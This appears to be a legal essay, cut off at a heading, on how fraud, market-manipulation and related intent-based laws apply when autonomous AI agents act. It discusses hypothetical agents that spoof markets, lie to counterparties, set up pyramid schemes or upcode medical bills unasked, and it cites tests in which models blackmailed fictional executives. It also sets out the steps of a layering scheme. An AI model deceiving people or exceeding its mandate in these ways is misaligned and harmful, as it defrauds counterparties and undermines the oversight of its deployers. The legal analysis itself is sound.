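# Intent-based offenses when an AI agent acts: fraud, market abuse and collusion

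## Intent in law and the problem an AI agent poses

Intent-based offenses are wrongs that a person commits only by acting with a particular state of mind. Fraud is the best known. Market manipulation often qualifies too, as does price-fixing, in which rivals agree on what to charge. Legislators and judges shaped these rules around people, whose reasons for lying, trading and making deals a court can try to reconstruct. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act on outside systems without anyone approving each step, can now do the same things. An agent may send a false message or place a deceptive order without being told to, and no court can convict the agent.

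Officials and practising lawyers disagree about how serious this problem is. In April 2023 the heads of several US federal agencies declared that existing laws cover AI. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a site that carries law-firm commentary, doubt that this is true of criminal law, where a culpable state of mind usually separates a wrongful act from an innocent one.

### Why serious offenses need a guilty mind

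A crime usually requires both forbidden conduct (the actus reus) and a particular state of mind (the mens rea, or guilty mind). Suppose two witnesses give the same false answer under oath, with the same effect on the trial, but one is lying and the other has misremembered. The one who misremembered has committed no crime. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that proposes law reform in England and Wales, explains that a perjury prosecutor must prove that the witness knew the statement was false or did not believe it to be true.

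One reason for requiring intent is that a conviction can take away people's liberty and, in rare cases, their lives. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practitioners, explains that societies therefore mostly keep it for deliberate wrongdoing. Another reason concerns blame. *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020) quotes an account of the guilty mind in which the guilty person need not have known that the act was wrong, but must have consciously made a choice to which blame could fairly attach. That account does not obviously apply to anyone when software selected the method and no human knew of it.

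### The ladder of mental states

American courts once sorted crimes into "general intent" and "specific intent" crimes, labels that critics found vague. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, adopted the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022), the Code has influenced American criminal law most through its provisions on culpability. Those provisions define four states of mind. Strict liability ranks below all four and does not require the prosecutor to prove any state of mind.

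US Supreme Court justices used examples of drivers to illustrate purpose, knowledge and recklessness in *Borden v. United States* (2021), a case about whether a reckless assault counts as a "violent felony". Everyday driving also provides examples of negligence and strict liability.

| State of mind | What the prosecutor must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The result was the person's conscious object | A driver steers straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him |
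| Knowledge | The person was aware that the result was practically certain, whether or not he wanted it | A getaway driver sees a pedestrian in his path and drives on, though he would prefer a clear road |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from law-abiding conduct | A driver goes through a neighbourhood at 80 miles per hour and runs over a child |
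| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk, and missing it was a gross deviation from reasonable care | A driver fails to notice weeks of worsening brakes and hits a cyclist |
| Strict liability | The conduct alone | A driver owes a speeding fine although a faulty speedometer showed a legal speed |

Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so a driver who did not see it can be negligent but not reckless. Under the Code, proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, and where a statute specifies no mental state, the prosecutor must show at least recklessness. Strict liability offenses are usually minor. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, for instance, requires one of the four mental states for every felony and misdemeanor but not for a "violation".

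A single offense can require different states of mind for different elements. The Law Commission's example is section 89 of the UK's Financial Services Act 2012, which covers a person who makes a false statement knowingly or recklessly. That person must also intend the statement to induce someone into an agreement, or be reckless about whether it will. The prosecutor therefore has to consider the speaker's state of mind about whether the statement is true and, separately, about its effect on the listener. The two tend to go together when the speaker is a human salesman, but a company that has handed its investor correspondence to an AI agent may intend to win investors and have no idea that the messages are false.

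Knowledge in this sense usually means knowledge of facts. A trader who knows the purpose of her orders cannot defend herself by saying she never read the statute. Some offenses, however, require that the defendant acted "willfully", which in US federal law generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

### Oblique intent and wilful blindness

Two doctrines stretch the top of the ladder, and both matter for firms that have some idea of what their agents do.

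Oblique intent covers a person who foresees a result as virtually certain without aiming at it. The leading English authority is *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. A man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury it could still find intent if the father had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and the jury convicted him of murder. The Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn held that a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result, but that the phrase "substantial risk" blurred the line between intention and recklessness.

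The threshold of virtual certainty is high. In a student exercise from Oxford University Press' *Guidance on answering questions in the book*, Bob sets fire to a house to frighten Peter, and Peter dies. Death may have been very likely, but Bob probably did not intend it, because it was not virtually certain. Lord Steyn also cautioned that "intent" need not have the same meaning throughout the criminal law, so a lawyer cannot assume that the *Woollin* test for murder also applies to market abuse. The American *Model Penal Code* treats foresight of a practically certain result as knowledge and defines "intentionally" as purposely. Foresight that allows an English court to find intent may therefore not establish it under a statute modelled on the Code.

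AI agents add a difficulty because they can act so many times. A firm's tests might show that its agent manipulates the market in one session out of a thousand. The firm would then foresee a small risk of manipulation in tomorrow's session, but would foresee that manipulation was almost certain to happen at some point in a year of many thousands of sessions. Neither the English test nor the Code's definition settles whether a court should consider the single session or the whole year.

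In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Indifference to a known risk is not enough. The case was a patent dispute over a deep fryer. Pentalpha had copied a rival's fryer from an overseas model, which carried no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer whether it was free to sell the product but did not mention the copying. The Court treated this as knowledge of the patent. Justice Kennedy dissented, objecting that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. The *Model Penal Code* is broader than the majority's test because it does not require deliberate steps. Awareness of a high probability that the fact exists is enough, unless the person actually believes it does not.

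A trading firm comes close to what Pentalpha did if it suspects its agent of manipulation and switches off the detailed order logs, but not if it never considered the possibility, however careless that was.

### Who can be an offender, and who stands around an agent

Criminal law punishes persons, including companies, which can be liable because the law attributes an employee's act or state of mind to the employer. An AI system has no legal personality in England, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. American law treats it as property, and Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed statutes against AI personhood.

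Any human or corporate defendant must therefore be the developer that built the AI system, the deployer that put it to work, or the user who gave it the task. If a laboratory trains a general model, a brokerage connects it to an exchange, and a client of the brokerage types in the instruction, each role belongs to a different party. A large trading house that trains and runs its own model fills all three roles.

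Real supply chains are longer. The Law Commission lists data collection, training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), software design, testing, release and monitoring, and a separate company may handle each. In its example of a medical diagnosis system, the healthcare provider can stop using the tool at any time but had little say in its design, while the company that prepared the data may have shaped the results substantially but never meets a patient. This is a problem for offenses of intent because knowledge is divided along with the work. The developer may know from testing that its model sometimes deceives people, but may not know that anyone has connected it to a stock exchange. The trader knows the market and the instruction, but may never have seen a test result.

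### A trading agent that manipulates unasked

In a hypothetical case, a firm tells a trading agent to maximise profit within set risk limits but does not say how. The agent places large sell orders, which push the price down, then cancels them within a second and buys at the lower price. Afterwards it tells a counterparty (the party on the other side of a trade) something false about its own position. A human trader who did this deliberately would face accusations of spoofing (placing orders one intends to cancel before anyone fills them) and possibly of fraud.

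It is unclear whether anyone intended this, since the firm wanted profit, which is lawful. The Mondaq article describes a similar case. A small firm programs its agent to obey securities law, but unknown to the firm, the training material contains a version of the US Code from before 2010, when Congress had not yet outlawed spoofing by name. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it often. The article reasons that no human at the firm acted "knowingly" or "willfully". At worst, someone was negligent in failing to catch the error, and negligence does not support a conviction under the spoofing statute, which carries up to ten years in prison.

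The agent's orders look purposeful, and if a human had placed them, a jury could infer intent from the pattern. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts use an agent's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent. The proxy would serve as evidence for tracing the agent's conduct to the choices of developers, deployers and users, and the paper rejects personhood for the machine. The Mondaq lawyers see two obstacles. The first is that corporate guilt in US law depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, and AI has no intent in the conventional sense. The second is that even if a court treated the agent as having intent, its workings may be too opaque for anyone to establish what that intent was. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law separate intent from guilt, arguing that AI agents may commit crimes intentionally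 and yet, like young children, not be blameworthy.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers it unjust to victims when a crime has occurred and nobody is liable, and points out that deterrence is lost too. The Law Commission is less concerned. It reasons that much of the harm humans cause also leads to no liability, so a gap needs filling only if it defeats the purposes for which the law imposes liability. The Law Commission's test is the better starting point because it makes the answer depend on the offense. For example, a rule against lying to investors may exist to punish liars or to keep the market honest, and leaving a machine unpunished undermines the second aim much more than the first.

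### The tool case and the hard case

Much AI-assisted crime raises none of these questions. If the trader had typed "spoof the market for me", the trader would be guilty, and the use of an agent would hardly matter. Krook calls this person the criminal user and finds the law straightforward; logs of what the user typed may even make the crime easier to prosecute. In November 2025, for example, the AI company Anthropic identified Chinese hackers who had used its model Claude to attack about thirty targets, with Claude carrying out most of the operation.

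Older law reaches the same result even when the go-between is human. In *Saunders and Archer*, an English case that Krook recounts, a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder although he never gave the child anything, while the wife was not guilty because she didn't know about the poison. Lawyers call someone in her position an innocent agent, and the doctrine assigns responsibility to the person who set events in motion with a guilty mind.

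It works only if such a person exists. The hard case is one in which the agent itself chooses the unlawful method. Krook imagines a user who asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has set up a pyramid scheme and hired staff to run it. *Hard AI Crime* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024) gives the example of a trading agent that manipulates markets despite its designer's best efforts, so that no one, human or artificial, can legitimately be punished. Their *Crimes without criminals* (2025) describes such harm as something no human planned or could have foreseen.

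Few cases meet that last condition if it is read strictly. The Law Commission observes that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected", and it cites a developer's tests of 16 advanced models, some of which blackmailed fictional executives even when directly instructed not to. A firm that deploys a trading agent today can hardly call misconduct of some kind unimaginable, though it may honestly not have foreseen the particular method used in a particular market. Most disputes will fall between the trader who orders the crime and the designer who could not have foreseen it, and the question in those disputes is whether there was recklessness.

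American prosecutors have seldom proved recklessness against makers of technology. Just Security recalls that Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, on the theory that executives knew of the design flaw and chose to save money. The jury acquitted. In 2019 prosecutors in Arizona declined to charge Uber over a self-driving car that had killed a pedestrian. The backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, later faced charges. By contrast, a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her two dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about 30 times, and she had ignored repeated warnings to muzzle and train them. The state's supreme court later held that such a conviction requires awareness of endangering another person's life.

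A trading firm that knows only that AI agents sometimes cheat knows much less about the specific danger than Knoller did. Its position would be much closer to hers if a manager had read a test log in which the same agent placed and cancelled large orders in the same pattern, and had still let it trade the next morning.

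## Fraud: whose false statement and whose knowledge

A person commits fraud by lying to get money or property, and a victim or prosecutor must prove each element of the fraud. Most of the elements are no harder to prove when an AI agent writes the falsehood. Suppose the trading agent that pushed a share price down and bought cheaply then offers some of its shares to a fund. It writes that the firm has no more to sell, although the firm holds ten times as many. The fund believes this and pays too much. The message was false, and the fund relied on it and lost money. But nobody at the firm knew about the message, and it is debatable whether the firm "made" it.

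### The elements of fraud

Deceit, the common-law version of fraud, is a civil claim in which the victim sues for damages. Legislators and regulators later added versions with different elements. In the table, a "material" falsehood is one important enough to influence a decision, and "scienter" is the state of mind that US securities law requires for fraud.

| Rule | Who brings the case | What they must prove about the statement | State of mind |
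|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit | The victim | It was false, and the victim relied on it and lost by it | Knowledge that it was false, or indifference to whether it was, and intent that the victim rely on it |
| US wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343) | A federal prosecutor | It was part of a scheme to get money or property by a material falsehood, and someone used a wire communication to carry out the scheme | Intent to defraud |
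| Rule 10b-5(b) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The SEC or an investor | It was a material untruth connected with buying or selling securities; an investor must also prove reliance and loss | Scienter |
| UK Fraud Act 2006, section 2 | A prosecutor | It was untrue or misleading | Dishonesty, knowledge that it was or might be untrue or misleading, and intent to gain or cause loss by making it |

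Neither criminal offense requires the lie to succeed. A prosecutor could bring charges even if the fund had not believed the message, so a case may depend almost entirely on the defendant's state of mind.

The wording of the wire fraud statute adds a difficulty because it covers "whoever" has devised or intends to devise a scheme to defraud, and that word does not include software. In Krook's pyramid scheme example, the agent writes the plan, designs the accounts and hires freelancers through Fiverr to set up a company and organise meetings. A prosecutor would have to show that the user, who had asked only for money, had at some point adopted the scheme.

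### Who makes the statement

Rule 10b-5(b) forbids a person to "make" an untrue statement, and the U.S. Supreme Court read that word narrowly in *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders* (2011). Janus Capital Management advised a family of mutual funds and helped to write their prospectuses, which suggested that it would curb a harmful trading practice called market timing. New York's attorney general then alleged that the adviser's parent company had secretly permitted the practice. The parent's share price fell by nearly a quarter, and its shareholders sued. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the maker of a statement is whoever has "ultimate authority" over its content and over whether and how to communicate it. The funds, which were legally separate from their adviser, had that authority. The majority compared the adviser to a speechwriter, who drafts words for which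 the speaker takes the credit or the blame.

On this test the trading firm probably made the statement to the fund. The message went out in the firm's name, which the majority considered strong evidence of who made a statement, and no other legal person could have approved or stopped it. The majority relied on formal authority, such as the funds' legal duty to file the prospectuses, and did not ask how closely the trustees had read them. That weakens any objection that nobody at the firm chose the words. The company that developed the model looks more like the speechwriter.

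This can mean that one party makes a false statement and only another knows it is false. Justice Breyer, dissenting, asked what would happen if guilty managers wrote a false prospectus and fooled an innocent board into issuing it. Apparently nobody would have "made" a false statement with the necessary knowledge. An AI developer might likewise know that its model invents facts when negotiating, and sell it to a trading firm that doesn't know. The firm would have made the statement without scienter, and the developer, who had the knowledge, would not have made it. An investor's suit under Rule 10b-5(b) would fail against both. The SEC, unlike private investors, can pursue those who aid a violation, but only if someone committed that violation.

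Later law has softened the effect of *Janus*. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), a banker had emailed investors falsehoods supplied by his boss. He was not their maker, but the Supreme Court held him liable under other parts of Rule 10b-5, which cover deceptive schemes, because he had spread them intending to defraud. Choudhuri, in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI fits this broader "scheme liability" well, both as a tool for manipulation and as a means of spreading falsehoods. Scheme liability would cover an employee who forwards an agent's message knowing it to be false, but it would not help if no human knew the message was false.

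English law is less developed on this point. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, is a legal statement on how existing law applies to AI. It was written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology, which published it in July 2026. According to Enyo Law's summary of the statement, *Liability in the age of AI*, there is no English authority on whether an AI can make a statement on behalf of a legal person. A company may be liable if it holds out a chatbot as communicating for it, or if it adopts what the chatbot wrote. Under the Fraud Act, a person who types false details into an automated system can make a representation even if no human reads it, but the Act has no matching provision for a representation that a machine composes.

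### What the speaker must know

The American starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). Leston Nay, president of a small Chicago brokerage, persuaded customers over more than two decades to invest in high-yield "escrow" accounts that did not exist. He had a rule that only he could open mail addressed to him, even when he was away. After his suicide exposed the fraud, the customers sued the brokerage's auditors, arguing that a proper audit would have uncovered the mail rule and then the fraud. They accused the auditors of "inexcusable negligence" but conceded that the auditors had not committed deliberate fraud.

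The customers lost because of that concession. The Court held that a private claim under Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, which it defined as intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Parts of the rule's text could cover conduct that merely has the effect of defrauding investors. But the rule could reach no further than the statute behind it, which refers to "manipulative" and "deceptive" devices, words that imply intent. A fund that accuses a trading firm only of failing to check its agent's messages is in much the same position as Nay's customers.

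The Court left open whether recklessness could ever be enough. The federal appeals courts that have since considered the question have accepted it, but they define recklessness strictly. In *Sundstrand v. Sun Chemical* (1977), one of them described it as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading investors, where the defendant either knows of the danger or could not have missed it. A 1995 statute also requires investors to set out facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, generally before they can demand the defendant's documents. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court explained that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. The best evidence against the trading firm would be its own test results and message logs, which the fund would not yet have seen.

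In English law, liability for deceit depends on whether the speaker honestly believed the statement. In *Derry v. Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company announced that they had the right to use steam power. They needed official consent, assumed they would get it, and were refused. The House of Lords held that they were not liable for deceit because they had honestly believed what they said. A statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true.

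This test fits an AI agent awkwardly, because the firm had no belief about a message it had never seen. One could argue that sending out statements without seeing them amounts to not caring whether they are true. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential American summary of the common law, supports that argument by treating a person as speaking fraudulently if they imply a basis for a statement and know that there is none. The firm would answer that it did have a basis, because the agent almost always told the truth in tests. The case would then depend on how good the tests were and what "almost always" meant.

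The Fraud Act's knowledge requirement is easier to satisfy, since a defendant need only know that a representation "might be" untrue, and anyone who uses a language model knows in general that its statements might be. But the defendant must also be dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people, judged on the facts as the defendant believed them to be, and must intend to make a gain or cause a loss *by making the representation*. The trading firm intended to make money, but if nobody there expected the agent to discuss the firm's holdings with buyers, it is hard to say that anyone intended to make money by giving a false account of them.

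### How a human may still be guilty

A person who orders a lie is as plainly guilty as one who orders spoofing, and the order need not be explicit. A trader who tells the agent to "say whatever gets the fund to buy" has accepted lying as a method. An instruction to "make me lots of money" is different, because there are many honest ways to carry it out. A user may also order a small fraud and get a larger one. Krook suggests that the user would be liable for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as a possible outcome, and cites the Privy Council's *Chan Wing-siu* (1984). The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intent, so such a user is less likely to be liable than Krook suggests.

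A person may also learn of the lie later and leave it uncorrected. In *DPP v Ray* (1974) a student ordered a restaurant meal intending to pay, changed his mind after eating it, stayed at the table until the waiter left the room, and then ran. The House of Lords held that by sitting there he had continued to represent that he would pay, and that this had become a deception. The same reasoning applies well to a manager at the trading firm who reads the agent's message before the fund has paid and says nothing.

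This also applies to the pyramid scheme. If the user shuts the scheme down on the day of discovering it, there was never a guilty mind. If the user leaves it open for another week and takes the deposits, a prosecutor can point to every payment made after the discovery. The common law is reluctant to punish people for doing nothing, but it makes an exception for those with power to control what is happening. In *Du Cros v Lambourne* (1907), the owner of a speeding car was guilty even if someone else was driving, because he was in the car and could have stopped it. Krook doubts that this exception covers a developer, who is not "in the passenger's seat" when someone else prompts the model, but it does describe a user who can switch the agent off. A conspiracy charge, however, would fail if the user and the agent were the only parties, since conspiracy requires an agreement between at least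 two people.

Two American prosecutions that Just Security compares suggest that developers have more protection when they learn that customers are using their products for fraud. Prosecutors charged managers of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, over prostitution advertisements that staff had edited, coaching the advertisers on how to get past the site's moderators. Juries convicted three of the managers, and two others pleaded guilty. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A developer that sells a general-purpose model and hears that some customers' agents lie looks more like FedEx. In August 2025 a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a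 crime".

Recklessness about a known tendency is the most contested route, and it applies differently to the two examples. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view that a developer or user could be liable in deceit for a chatbot's falsehood only if they intended the false output or were reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. A firm that sets an agent to negotiate with buyers wants the buyers to believe it, so the remaining question is how much the firm knew about the agent's tendency to make false statements. The user who asked for money may never have imagined that the agent would address investors. Such a user did not intend anyone to believe anything, and would escape a deceit claim even if trusting the agent was foolish.

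Criminal fraud is even harder to prove this way. Some American courts allow a jury to infer intent to defraud from reckless indifference to the truth, but the jury must still find that intent. It might do so if a manager had initialed a log showing that the agent had lied to three earlier buyers, but probably not if the only evidence were a general warning in the developer's documentation that the model can make mistakes.

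Innocent agency, the doctrine used to convict the husband with the poisoned apple, adds little when the only go-between is software. A fraudster who sends false emails with a mailing program is simply the sender. US federal law also treats anyone who "willfully causes" an act as a principal if the act would be a crime had they done it themselves. The doctrine matters more in the pyramid scheme, where the agent hires people. Krook's user did not plan the fraud, but a user who did would be guilty through the hired recruiters, even if the recruiters did not know about it.

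The recruiters' liability depends on what they know. Someone who only books a meeting room is innocent, but someone who works out that the promised returns are impossible and keeps promising them is personally committing fraud, whether or not a court can convict whoever did the hiring. The only person guilty of the pyramid scheme could therefore be a freelancer paid by the hour. Krook expects police to have a strong incentive to pursue such workers when they are the only people anyone can identify.

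### Rules that need no guilty mind

Other rules against false statements avoid the problem because they do not depend on intent. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that matters to their decisions. It has long treated pyramid schemes as a violation, and it could seek an order closing the agent's scheme without proving that the user knew of it. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said there is "no AI exemption" from existing law, and her assurance is most convincing here. The remedy is weaker, however, because the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the FTC cannot recover victims' money under the provision it uses to seek injunctions in court, and other routes to compensation have their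 own conditions.

Securities law has similar rules. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the SEC need not prove scienter to obtain an injunction under two provisions of the Securities Act of 1933. One covers obtaining money through untrue statements when selling securities, which fits the trading firm's sale to the fund quite closely. Choudhuri points to section 11 of the same Act, under which underwriters and others can be liable for careless errors in the documents that accompany a new share issue.

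The best-known decision on an AI system's false statement also rests on carelessness. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. The reply linked to a page with the true policy, which excluded applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund but did not get it.

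Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline was negligent, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for the whole website. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages.

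The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, and it did not need to consider what anyone at the airline knew. It made this finding even though the airline had given no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and it gave weight to the airline's failure to explain why customers should double-check one part of the site against another. That comes close to holding a company to whatever its chatbot tells consumers. The fund could not count on the same result, because the duty of care in *Moffatt* arose between a business and its customer, and a court might expect professional traders to look after themselves.

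### Lawyers who see a gap and lawyers who do not

Peterson and Nolette, the lawyers writing on Mondaq, are among those who see a real gap in the law. In one of their examples, a struggling hospital tells an agent to bill the government, maximise receipts and obey the law. After some months the agent calculates that the hospital will fail without more income, and starts entering codes for costlier treatments than patients received. A human who did this knowingly and willfully would face up to ten years in prison for health care fraud. As in their spoofing example, they find negligence at worst, and they expect prosecutors to turn to civil statutes, some of which allow double or triple damages. The False Claims Act is an obvious candidate, since it covers false bills to the government and defines knowledge to include reckless disregard of the truth.

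Krook also finds a gap. He considers five scenarios, each with four possible defendants, and counts one outcome in which the defendant is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the defendant escapes liability. The count overstates the problem because one of the four defendants in every scenario is the AI agent, which no court can convict. It also does not show how often each scenario would occur.

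The Taskforce takes the opposite view, that English law can generally deal with harm from AI without a new regime. It thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, is more doubtful, because the law of misrepresentation depends on human intention and agency. The Taskforce and the lawyers on Mondaq, Peterson and Nolette, disagree less than it seems, because they were writing about different areas of law. The Taskforce was writing about private law and mainly about unintended harm, where negligence is the main basis for liability. Peterson and Nolette were writing about prison sentences, and they too expect civil law to fill part of the gap.

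The main disagreement is about how many firms are as ignorant as the hospital in the example. Peterson and Nolette assume that no human knew. In a real hospital, somebody would probably notice receipts rising while patient numbers stayed the same, and a manager who noticed and chose not to ask would be close to wilful blindness. Ropes & Gray lawyers advise financial firms to document what users intended and to audit their trading algorithms regularly. Records of honest instructions would help a firm in court, but if an audit turned up false messages, the firm would then have the knowledge required for a fraud case. Recklessness therefore seems likely to cover many repeated lies but few first ones, and to cover them better in civil cases than in criminal ones.

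Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that very few cases on AI liability have reached the courts, and *Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that binds no other court. Judges have yet to decide whether knowing that an agent sometimes lies amounts to recklessness about a particular lie, or how often it must lie before it does. Juries will also have their own views about what an honest business does after the first false message. Peterson and Nolette expect those views to change as people get used to working with agents, so a jury might one day find that the hospital's managers acted "knowingly" on facts that would not support a conviction now.

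## Market manipulation and insider dealing: rules about purpose and rules about effect

The trading agent's message to the fund was false, and a court could establish this by comparing it with the firm's records. The agent's orders are harder to judge. Its offers to sell shares were real, because anyone could have accepted them and the firm would then have had to deliver the shares. Honest traders also cancel orders all the time, because prices move or clients change their minds. Often an order is manipulative only because of the reason someone had for placing it, and when an AI agent places the order, perhaps nobody had a reason.

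### The same orders, lawful or unlawful

Between 2010 and 2016, according to the SEC, a foreign day-trading firm named Avalon manipulated hundreds of American stocks through a New York broker, Lek Securities. Avalon used "layering", a form of spoofing that involves orders at several prices. A trader explained the method in an email to the broker's chief executive, Samuel Lek. In the trader's example, the best buy order for a stock is at $90.09 and the best sell order is at $90.14. The trader places buy orders at $90.10, $90.11, $90.12 and so on until the price reaches $90.20, sells a large block of shares there, and cancels the buy orders. Then the trader does the same in reverse, with sell orders, and buys the block back at $90.05.

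When the SEC sued, the broker argued that Avalon's orders could not have misled anyone because they were "live, real, and actionable". Judge Cote (2017), in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Lek Securities Corporation*, rejected the argument and let the case proceed, quoting an appeals court's remark that sometimes "scienter is the only factor that distinguishes legitimate trading from improper manipulation". A jury later found Avalon and its two principals liable, and each had to pay $7.5 million in penalties. The SEC (2022) reported that an appeals court upheld the judgment.

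The broker also raised a smaller objection that is more relevant to AI. It complained that the SEC had not shown what Avalon's day traders, mostly in Eastern Europe and Asia, intended when they placed the orders. Cote answered that the SEC's case was against Avalon and its principals, so the relevant intent was theirs. A regulator can therefore win without proving that whoever placed the orders had a guilty mind. It still has to prove that someone above them had one, and in the trading agent's case no one may have had one.

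### The American rules

The SEC polices trading in securities such as shares. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) polices trading in futures and related products. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Both agencies enforce several rules against manipulation that require different states of mind.

| Rule | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of transactions that creates active trading in a security or moves its price | Purpose of inducing others to buy or sell |
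| Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b), with Rule 10b-5 | A manipulative or deceptive device in securities trading | Scienter, which in most courts includes severe recklessness |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | A manipulative device or scheme to defraud in futures, swaps or commodities | Intent or recklessness |
| Spoofing ban | A bid or offer on a CFTC-regulated market | Intent to cancel it before anyone fills it |
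| Closing-period ban | Disorderly trading while such a market sets its settlement price | Intent or recklessness |
| Ban on "violating bids or offers" | Buying above the lowest available offer, or selling below the highest available bid | None |

Congress added the last three in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Trade associations asked the CFTC to require an intent to manipulate for all of them, since honest trading can look like a violation from outside. The CFTC refused in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) because the statute mentions no such intent. A trader who floods an exchange with orders just to slow a rival's system can therefore be guilty of spoofing without trying to move the price. But the trader must intend to cancel the orders, and recklessness is not enough.

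Kluchenek (2013), in *Deterring Disruption*, read the ban on violating bids or offers as a strict liability offense because the text names no state of mind, and the CFTC reads it the same way. That reading avoids the question of an AI agent's intent, but the ban applies only where traders can choose which bids and offers to accept. On an exchange whose software automatically matches each order with the best price, nobody can skip a better offer, so an AI agent trading there could not break the rule.

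Rule 180.1 is more useful to a regulator because, as the CFTC explained when adopting it, the rule applies whether or not anyone intended to create an artificial price or did create one. Lawyers at Clifford Chance object to how the CFTC uses the recklessness standard. They argue that Congress borrowed the wording of section 10(b) and gave no sign of wanting a different scienter requirement. This dispute matters less than it might seem for firms with AI agents, because the CFTC's definition of recklessness is close to the strict one that appeals courts apply under Rule 10b-5. A firm whose staff honestly had no idea that their agent was spoofing would probably escape liability on either reading.

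The SEC also does not need to prove scienter under section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act, the other provision that *Aaron v. SEC* exempted from that requirement. It covers a course of business that "operates" as a fraud on a purchaser, and Cote allowed a claim under it against the broker that had given Avalon access to the market. Because the fraud must be on a purchaser, the provision suits fake buy orders, which raise the price that a real buyer pays, better than the agent's fake sell orders, which mislead people into selling too cheaply.

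### Europe's separate tracks for fines and prison

Under Article 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation, manipulation includes placing an order that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. This test is about the order's effect, and the article does not mention the trader's purpose. Traders who had legitimate reasons are exempt only if they also prove that they followed a market practice the regulator accepts. National regulators enforce the rule with administrative penalties, and member states must allow fines on a company to reach at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover.

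Purpose still matters when regulators set a fine, because they must consider how far the offender was to blame. It also seems to matter in deciding whether a signal is "false", since an offer of 30,000 shares is a true signal only if the seller wants to sell 30,000 shares. A regulator could infer an AI agent's intent from its behaviour, by checking how often it left similar orders open long enough to trade and whether it cancelled them whenever a buyer came close. An annex to the regulation lists orders that change the visible order book and are removed before execution as a possible indicator of manipulation.

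A separate 2014 directive requires most EU countries to make market manipulation a crime, at least when it is serious and intentional, and to set the maximum prison sentence at four years or more.

The United Kingdom kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held in a case about Winterflood Securities, decided under an earlier statute, that the regulator could penalize market abuse without proving a purpose of distorting the market. By contrast, the criminal offense in section 90 of the Financial Services Act 2012, which carries up to ten years in prison, applies to a person who creates a false or misleading impression of an investment's market, price or value only if that person intended to create the impression. The prosecutor must also prove a further mental element, such as an intention to induce others to trade. A manager who did not know that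 the agent was placing the orders did not intend them to create any impression.

### The trading agent's orders under three rules

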